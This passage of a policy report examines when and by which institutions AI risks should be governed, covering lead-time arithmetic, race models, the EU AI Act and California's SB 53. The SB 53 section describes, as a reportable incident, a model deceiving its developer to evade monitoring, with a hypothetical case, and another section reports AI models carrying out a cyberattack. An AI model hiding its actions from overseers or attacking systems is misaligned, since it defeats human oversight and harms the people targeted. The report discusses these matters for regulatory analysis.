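Protection takes three years and costs 1. The harm costs 10 if it comes before protection is ready. The table compares a risk with a median estimate of six years and one with a median estimate of two years.

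| | Six-year median | Two-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that harm comes before protection, if work starts now | 19% | 69% |
| Expected harm avoided by starting now instead of never | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Expected harm added by starting a year late | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Preparing is worthwhile in both cases, because the benefit-to-cost ratios, 8.1 and 3.1, are both above 1. But an official who sorted the risks by median date would probably assign the two-year risk to a rule-maker and the six-year risk to a foresight body. If the foresight body only studied the six-year risk, nobody would begin preparing for it, even though the preparation would be worth about eight times its cost.

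The 19% and the 69% describe harm that comes too soon for a three-year programme to stop, so multiplying either by 10 does not give the benefit of preparing. Such a programme therefore offers less benefit against the two-year risk, even though that risk is more urgent. Speed matters much more for the two-year risk. If an institution could get protection working in one year instead of three, the expected harm avoided would rise from 3.1 to 8.1.

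A year's delay adds the same expected harm for both risks because it raises the chance of being late by about 11 percentage points in each case. The harms match exactly because of the numbers chosen, but the example shows that a later median date doesn't always reduce the harm from delay.

Officials who put a median date into Mosca's rule accept an even chance that the harm will come before protection is ready. In the example, the six-year risk has a three-year lead time, so the rule would let them wait three years and have protection ready in year six. Officials who want a smaller chance of being late need an earlier date from the same forecast. If they accept a 10% chance, the date is 2.2 years away, and with a three-year lead time they are already late. If they accept a 20% chance, the date is 3.1 years away and they have to start almost immediately.

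All these figures are based on the assumptions that the harm will certainly come one day, that it happens once, and that it is equally severe whenever it comes. They also depend on protection working perfectly after three years and not at all before, future losses counting as much as present ones, and preparation not changing the date. The first assumption matters most, since many AI risks may never happen. For the six-year risk, preparing now is better than never preparing if the chance that the harm ever comes is above about 12%. For the two-year risk, the chance has to be above about 33%.

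### Waiting for information

An institution that waits may learn that it doesn't need to act. Suppose officials aren't sure whether the six-year risk is real, and a year of research would settle the question. If they wait and the risk isn't real, they save the cost of preparation, which is 1. If it is real, waiting adds 1.1 in expected harm. Waiting is therefore better if they put the chance that the risk is real below about 47%. Few studies settle a question completely, so in practice the chance would have to be lower. If the research teaches them nothing, waiting has no benefit in this example.

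*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a general rule for choices in biology, economics and machine learning. It is best to wait while the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates are equal. The discount rate includes hazards, such as the chance that an animal dies before it gets the reward. For a regulator, the reward from waiting is a better-informed decision, and one hazard is that the harm happens before the decision is made. When new evidence moves the forecast date much earlier, that hazard usually rises, and research that was worth waiting for may no longer be worth the delay.

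The value of waiting also depends on how much is left to learn. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) examines irreversible choices and finds that delay is best when the options are hard to tell apart and waiting does fairly little harm. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring the security of encryption, treats the timing of a change as this kind of problem and shows that the answer reduces to Mosca's inequality when the arrival date is certain. Mosca's rule therefore suits decisions where there is nothing more to learn about the date, which is rarely the case with AI.

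Officials can often learn and prepare at the same time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In the model, greater uncertainty raises the value of delaying an irreversible commitment, but it can also raise the value of a small trial, because the possible loss is limited and the company learns from it. A government unsure about a risk could train testers and draft legal powers before deciding whether to pass a law. If this cut the lead time in the worked example from three years to two, the chance of being late for the six-year risk would fall from 19% to 8%.

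Waiting is worse when harm builds up in the meantime. In encryption, attackers keep copying data while organisations wait, so each year of delay exposes more secrets. Shaw calculates this loss in dollars per year and adds it to the expected loss from ordinary hacking, so that an organisation can put both on one list. In an example based on a national identity system, registration records sent in by enrolment centres moved from sixth place to first.

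In Shaw's estimates for the most important data, the arrival date of the quantum computer explained only 3–17% of the uncertainty, while the value of the data and how much of it was new each year explained 73–91%. Shaw's inputs were assumptions drawn from public documents, and the percentages depend on the ranges he chose. The date may matter more for AI, because some of the AI forecasts described earlier stretch over decades, whereas his two arrival scenarios had medians of about 10 and 15 years. Even so, officials who work only on refining a date may be neglecting estimates that would change the decision more.

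Shaw also compared one combined list with two separate queues. When a single team finished all the ordinary security work before starting the quantum work, or the reverse, losses were 27–150% above the lowest possible. When the team worked from one list ordered by yearly loss, they were 5–10% above it. Institutions with their own staff can work in parallel, so the result doesn't apply directly to governments. It is more relevant to an office that handles both present and future risks and always does the present ones first.

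### The length of a technology race

The time left before a breakthrough can also affect which behaviour needs regulating. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers racing for supremacy in a field of AI. Each race has W rounds. Developers earn a small benefit, b, in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. Safety precautions take money and time. A developer that skips them moves s times as fast, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. It may also be caught, in which case it earns nothing for that round. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

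In a short race, the prize divided by the number of rounds is much larger than the benefit per round, so speed matters most. If all developers skip precautions, they progress s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. As a group they do better by being careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1, which is the same as

p > 1 − 1/s.

But a developer who skips precautions also takes the whole prize from careful rivals. Careful behaviour therefore spreads only when the risk is considerably higher:

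p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, but competition makes them careless. Han and colleagues think regulation helps in this range. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation because they fear disaster. Below 33%, forcing them to slow down would reduce social welfare as defined in the model.

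In a long race, the benefit per round matters more than the distant prize, and careful developers do better over a wider range of conditions. A regulator might then find that developers are too cautious. Han and colleagues find that when the risk of disaster is low, encouraging developers to take more risks could increase welfare. This policy could become harmful if the forecast moved from the distant future to the near future.

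A calendar date doesn't show which kind of race is under way, because the model measures length in rounds and compares the final prize with current earnings. A ten-year race could count as short if the prize were large enough. A more serious weakness is that the model defines welfare as the average payoff to the developers. Han and colleagues also tested disasters that hurt other developers and got similar results, but they did not count harm to the public. Because of that omission, speed can be the better choice in the model even when the chance of disaster is as high as 30%. A regulator who counted the public's losses would require precautions at much lower risks.

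The regulator would also need to know s and p. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, accepts that the data to estimate them usually don't exist early in a technology's development. He suggests letting companies choose whether to sign binding safety agreements and punishing only those that sign and then break them. In his simulations, this gave good results without over-regulation.

### Problems that can be left until later

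MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that only some problems can wait for superintelligent AI. Some people who expect such AI would leave most other problems to it, because if it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, it could solve them better than people can now. The paper considers a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress takes a few years. At ten times the usual pace, for example, a danger that seemed 30 years away would arrive in three, and a foresight body might have to hand it to a rule-maker almost at once.

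Their test for deferring a problem has three parts. People should work on a problem now if it will arise before they have superintelligent help, if the opportunity to deal with it will close before then, or if they can change when or how people use that help.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the first country or company to exploit resources in space could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Settlement of other star systems may be far off, so a fixed-window rule would assign the question of who owns these resources to a foresight body. But countries may agree to fair rules only while none of them has a clear lead. If that opportunity closes early, negotiators need to begin long before anyone leaves the solar system.

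Biological weapons could become a problem early, so MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment and installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights as soon as possible. They also worry that governments might ignore good advice from AI out of inertia or distrust. Building reliable AI fact-checkers and forecasters now could make people more willing to use such advice, which would make it safer to leave other problems until later.

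This test requires a forecast of the order of events, so its assignments may stay the same after some revisions that would change those of a fixed-window rule. If the danger and the AI that could help with it are both expected two years earlier, their order doesn't change. But the time people need to negotiate a treaty may not shrink by two years, so the opportunity could still disappear. The test also leaves little room for error about alignment. If the AI doesn't do what people intend, every problem they left for it remains unsolved, and they also have a dangerous AI to deal with.

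### Sorting by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 scheme adds the size of the harm to its timing. It has four categories:

| | Local or easily corrected harm | Widespread harm |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Rapid response | Pre-deployment safeguards |
| Less urgent | Routine management | Long-term monitoring |

Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how quickly it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether it is reversible. Officials judge both qualitatively because the scheme sets no numerical thresholds.

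Fraud is a natural candidate for rapid response. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials. Under the scheme, platforms and institutions should share reports so they can recognise similar cases, warn people and help victims. Pre-deployment safeguards can include testing the model and postponing its release. Routine management relies on quality checks, human review and user complaints.

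Employment, which fitted none of Amodei's windows, belongs under long-term monitoring. The harm may have begun, but it builds up slowly and affects many people. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study that found 285,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 in work in June 2026 than four years earlier. Of those lost jobs, 268,000 were in industries highly exposed to AI. The study couldn't separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in hiring, so there is good reason to keep monitoring. Governments could use the findings to adjust training and help people change jobs.

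The four categories are kinds of response, so a government would still have to choose the institutions. Compliance bodies could handle much of the rapid response and routine management, while pre-deployment safeguards may need new law. Risks of the same type can belong in different categories. The World Internet Conference recommends regularly reviewing how risks are sorted as AI and the evidence change.

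The parts of the definition of urgency can conflict. For example, a sudden, irreversible harm might not be expected for ten years but take nine years to prevent. An official who looked at present incidents would call it less urgent and choose monitoring, although there would be nothing to monitor until it was too late. Only one year would remain to begin prevention, so an official who looked at the time left to intervene would choose safeguards. Under the World Internet Conference's exception for widespread, hard-to-reverse harms, safeguards would be the right choice.

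Officials could make the judgement more consistent by subtracting lead time from the risk horizon. In the worked example, they have three years to begin work on the six-year risk if they use the median date. If they use the date by which harm has a 10% chance of occurring, the time to begin has already passed.

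## What decides besides the date: evidence, authority and politics

Rules that assign risks by expected date work only if officials are free to follow them. Often they are not, because who handles a risk depends on whether anyone has seen the harm happen, whether an institution already has the legal power to act, or who gains from calling the risk near or distant.

### Observed harm

Visible harm can put a risk on the agenda without any forecast. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) attributes shifts in AI policy to high-profile incidents involving discrimination, secrecy and surveillance. Its examples include the backlash against an algorithm Britain used in selecting visa applicants, a law on the use of AI in job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves.

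People may also treat an incident as evidence of worse to come, and then argue about what it proves. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited the attack in September when he called for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the risks of AI overblown. Five years earlier, Stix and Maas had described this kind of disagreement between researchers who treat the failures of present systems as small-scale versions of later dangers and those who think nobody can extrapolate that far.

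### Existing authority

A body that already has the power to act can do so regardless of forecasts. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department, which licenses exports, issued a rule on advanced American AI chips that would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a US licence. The aim was to stop China from using computing power based there. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) links the timing to an espionage scandal around Huang, which had strengthened calls in Congress for tighter export controls. The article mentions no estimate of when AI might cause harm.

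Authority can also lapse. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and ABC News reports that he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months later.

For some risks, nobody has clear authority. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) compares warnings about AI with those before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay but overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. Everyone knew whose decision it was, although the disaster shows that authority doesn't guarantee a good decision. Price found no comparable institution for judging warnings about AI. The EU's AI Office has since gained the power to examine general-purpose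 models, which fills part of that gap in Europe.

### The dispute over near and distant risks

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics including the editors of *Nature*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied that such talk draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wanted people to spend their time on privacy, bias and the environment instead. In 2016, well before ChatGPT, he had co-written a warning about misplaced fears of AI.

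One of their arguments, made by the computer scientist Mark Riedl, is that research money and attention are limited, so work on one risk may leave less for another. They also question motives. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, suspected the signatories of wanting regulators that would protect their position, and of trying to slow or distort the EU's AI Act.

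Price makes the opposite complaint, that critics push catastrophic risks "aside, or into the distant future" because they consider them speculative. He argues that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they treat many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have had, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for *Challenger*, while NASA engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole human species, Price suggests an upper limit of roughly 1 in 10 million, based on the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

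One objection is that this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, for example, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Price argues persuasively that "speculative" is not a sufficient reason for delay. But his principle requires only that someone take the risk seriously, which could mean a law or a foresight study. Officials choosing between them would still need to know how long protection takes to build.

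The arguments about motive are weaker because people on every side have something to gain. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more government oversight, which counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe serves to avoid regulation. Their request fits Bryson's suspicion better, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they are worried. Huang's company sold chips and stood to lose sales in a slowdown. Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings unless the attacks bear on whether the warning is credible.

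*The Stories We Govern By* compares three manifestos whose positions also imply different institutions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to threaten human survival, calls for international coordination to halt or strictly regulate its development. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulators mainly as obstacles to progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present injustice, wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and harmful systems to be refused. One text per camp is too few to show what most of its members believe, but the comparison helps explain why a better forecast might not lead the camps to agree.

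### Experiments on the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on members of the public in three online experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All 10,800 participants came from Prolific, a research recruitment service, and nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced by gender and political views.

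Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

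If catastrophe headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 0.18 higher | 0.12 higher, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 0.36 higher, not significant | 0.07 higher, not significant |
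| Impact (1 to 10) | 0.42 lower, borderline | 0.11 higher, not significant |

Significance here takes account of the 69 hypotheses tested. Only the fall in perceived impact supports the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But in the third study every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

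*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes's own, more careful summary in a University of Zurich announcement is that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The careful version is the right one for anyone assigning work to institutions. A participant can give two risks the highest rating without taking anything from either, but a minister with forty inspectors has to divide them. The participants weren't answering as legislators or budget officers, and reading five headlines is very different from living through years of news coverage. The second study also measured support for AI policies, but supporting a policy doesn't fund it. To find out whether talk of catastrophe takes resources from work on present harms, researchers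 would have to track budgets, staff and legislative time before and after a surge of attention like the one in 2023.

Politicians may feel more pressure over present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate extinction to their own lives. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, action on a risk that looks distant may lack voters' support even when officials accept the forecast.

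### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas think people who worry about different periods can often support the same policy. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits cases where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

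Stix and Maas propose four areas for such agreements: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from hidden manipulation. Two people could support the same disinformation law, one to protect the next election and the other because they think a society that cannot agree on facts will handle advanced AI badly. Stix and Maas also hope for rules that work at today's level of AI but would not become obsolete if AI advanced, and so would need less revision each time a forecast changed.

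Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out in advance where they will break down. An agreement made too early may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. If the wording is loose, the parties may agree only on a vague principle such as "responsible AI". They therefore recommend tying agreements to concrete actions, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

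Two sides that agree on a policy may still disagree about how to divide resources. Suppose both support compulsory testing before release, one because of bias and the other because of hacking. If the testing office can afford only one set of tests in its first year, the two sides will disagree again over which tests to fund.

A 2023 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* recommends dealing with the disagreement openly, using standard risk management. Analysts place each risk on a grid according to its likelihood and impact. In the article's illustration, human extinction from runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower total impact. An organisation can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. The effort on each risk should be proportionate to its level, and the responses should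 fit together. A chemical company, for example, can prevent spills this year while planning to replace a carbon-intensive business model that may not survive.

This method usefully makes a decision to do nothing visible, since a company that tolerates extinction risk for now has to record that choice. But the grid can't supply the probabilities, which are much of what the two sides disagree about. The article also accepts that some critics see putting numbers on risks as a political act and would probably refuse to take part. The grid has no place for lead time either.

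### President Trump's statements in autumn 2026

Official descriptions of a risk can change within weeks. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 13 September 2026 that Trump had played down the risks of AI but said guardrails could be added. The next day Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He was denying that the risk existed, not calling it distant, and on that view no institution would have anything to do about it.

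On 29 September Trump said he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a federal task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred term for AI. Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead…* (2026) names Clayton as its leader and lists Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as a member, along with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) has Clayton and Ferguson leading it together. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its stated job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans'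 interests. The announcement did not separate present risks from later ones.

In November Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not leave the United States far behind China. Reuters noted in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. On 19 November he told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he said his government opposed regulation that would stifle it.

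None of these reports attributes the changes to a new forecast. Trump's most consistent reason was competition with China. The change may also be smaller than it looks, because he had mentioned guardrails the day before the "hoax" posts, and "bad elements" need not include AI taking over the world.

Even the wording of the last statement is uncertain. Business Standard quotes Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the phrase as "globalist regulation". American agencies would have reason to expect opposition to strong rules of their own if he said "robust", but if he said "globalist", he was rejecting international control and could still support domestic guardrails.

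## What compliance bodies, rule-makers and foresight bodies can each do

An institution can use only the powers and procedures it has, regardless of why it was assigned a risk. These determine how soon it can act and which harms it can't handle.

### A serious incident under the EU AI Act

Companies that supply high-risk AI systems in the EU must report "serious incidents". The AI Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim of the reporting is to create an early warning system that helps authorities notice harmful patterns.

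Suppose that in 2028 a French ambulance service starts using a new AI system to rank emergency calls, a use the Act lists as high-risk. The system ranks a heart attack as minor, the ambulance arrives late and the caller dies. The supplier must report the death to France's market surveillance authority, a national office that checks whether products are safe and legal. The report is due as soon as the supplier suspects a causal link, and no later than ten days after it learns of the death. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A supplier that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report first.

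The supplier must then investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include taking the system off the market. The authority must also notify the Commission.

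If one company, or companies in the same group, made both the ranking system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the supplier usually reports to the AI Office instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the Digital Omnibus, gives that office sole supervision of most such systems. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the supplier or its legal representative is located. For an American company with a representative in Ireland, that is the Irish authority. The provision doesn't mention the authority in France, where the caller died.

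The EU AI Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms.

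A first response can therefore come within days, but proving that a company broke the law takes longer. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give it access to an AI system. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it rules against it, and can then impose fines. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the office to step in, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

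The ambulance example is set in 2028 because the reporting duty may have little effect before then. In 2025 the European Commission said that the incident rules would apply from August 2026. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk until at least December 2027. On a plain reading, suppliers will have a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems for 16 months before any system legally counts as high-risk. The Commission's guidance, due in August 2025, could clear this up, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported after the Omnibus passed that the final version had still not appeared.

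The high-risk rules generally don't cover systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly. But suppliers of such systems to public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the ambulance service had bought the same system in November 2027, the supplier might have had no duty under the Act to report a death in 2028.

Reports also need someone to receive them. EU countries had to choose their market surveillance authorities by August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, about a year later, only a few had told the Commission which office would be their main point of contact.

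### A critical safety incident under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury
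- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

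Suppose engineers at an AI company in San Francisco discover that a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, and conclude that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company has 15 days from the discovery to report this to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police.

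The emergency office reviews the report, which is exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million fails to report, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't let the emergency office order a company to switch off a model.

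Unlike most reportable incidents, deception by an AI model can be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Reports of it give a compliance body early evidence about loss of control, a risk that governments have often left to foresight bodies. However, the company first judges whether the deception materially raised the risk, and outsiders may never learn of a case it judged harmless.

If spies steal a model's weights and nobody is injured, SB 53 does not require a report. But a company that has signed the EU's code of practice would have five days to report the same theft to the AI Office.

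### Harms that no rule names

"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, spread while the AI Act did not ban them. Police could sometimes use criminal law against the people who made or shared the images. But officials enforcing the Act's bans had no ban to enforce against an app's maker, however many complaints they received.

The Commission identified this gap on 22 May 2026, in its first review of the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Omnibus then added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The review probably did not start the process, because Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on the Omnibus in the same month. Supporters of a ban were fortunate that a suitable bill was already under negotiation.

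Legislators had to define exactly what the ban covered to make it enforceable. It applies to realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent, and to child sexual abuse material. The first category excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. A supplier breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can check this by testing the system and examining its safeguards, but has no comparable test for a broad concern, such as that AI will weaken people's trust in each other.

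The AI Act allows some action beyond its specific rules. If a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, a national authority can order its supplier to deal with the danger. But this power covers only systems already on the high-risk list, so it doesn't help with dangers from kinds of systems that legislators never thought to include.

Exemptions can also leave gaps. The US defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, but this excludes systems still in research or testing and those used by fewer than 500 people in the department each year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The user threshold keeps the work manageable. However, some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and it is unclear how the Pentagon will assess those.

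### The EU AI Act from proposal to application

The table combines dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) with the original dates for the high-risk rules.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
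| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and enforcement begins for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on sexual deepfake and child abuse systems apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

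The two-year lead time for the general-purpose rules leaves out drafting and negotiation. The first high-risk rules will have taken six years and eight months from the Commission's proposal, and the last more than seven years. The general-purpose rules took less time because they weren't in the proposal. Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations, which shows that legislators can extend a bill to a new technology while they are still working on it.

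The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The Act sets general requirements, and standards turn them into specific steps a company can follow. A company that meets an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

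The Commission proposed tying the deadlines to the readiness of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. Companies can now plan around a known deadline, but the standards could be late again.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus failed to fix this. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained more time. People who want stronger protection could also criticise the Omnibus, but for the opposite reason, since the delay leaves job applicants and students without these safeguards for another 16 months. The delay matters less for forecasts of very advanced AI in 2027, because the Omnibus did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models.

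The Omnibus took only eight months from proposal to publication. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it entered into force six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. EU legislators can therefore act quickly when a deadline is close and most of them agree. Postponing a duty is an easy case, since nobody has to build a testing laboratory or hire inspectors, but the same law also created the new bans and gave the AI Office more powers.

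### Changing the AI Act without a new law

Several parts of the AI Act let officials respond to new technology without going through the full legislative process. One is a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its maker has extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

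A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above. Its maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The maker can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

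The threshold applies to new models automatically, so officials don't need to forecast when a dangerous one will arrive. But computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability, a new model could match one that is just above the threshold today and still fall well below it.

The Commission can change the threshold with a delegated act, a rule it adopts using powers that Parliament and the Council have given it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The rule can take effect sooner if both say they won't object. The Commission also needs time to draft the rule and consult experts, but the process avoids a negotiation over the whole Act.

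The Commission can also use delegated acts to add uses to the high-risk list, within the broad areas the list already covers. It can't use them to change the list of banned practices in Article 5, so a ban on nudification apps required new legislation. This limit sensibly keeps decisions to prohibit whole uses of AI with elected politicians, but it makes the Act slower to change where the harm may be worst.

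A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to act. It can ask for information, test the model and designate it as posing systemic risk, even if the model is below the computing threshold. Most foresight bodies have no such legal route to enforcers.

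Finally, the Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029. The first review of the lists came almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Apart from the gap on sexual deepfakes, the Commission found that the high-risk list needed no immediate changes and that it was too early to judge how well the existing bans worked. Scheduling reviews ensures that the Commission considers whether changes are needed, but it may have little evidence to use in an early review.

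SB 53 has a weaker version of this. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the law's main definitions, including which models it covers. The changes would take effect only if the state legislature passed them.

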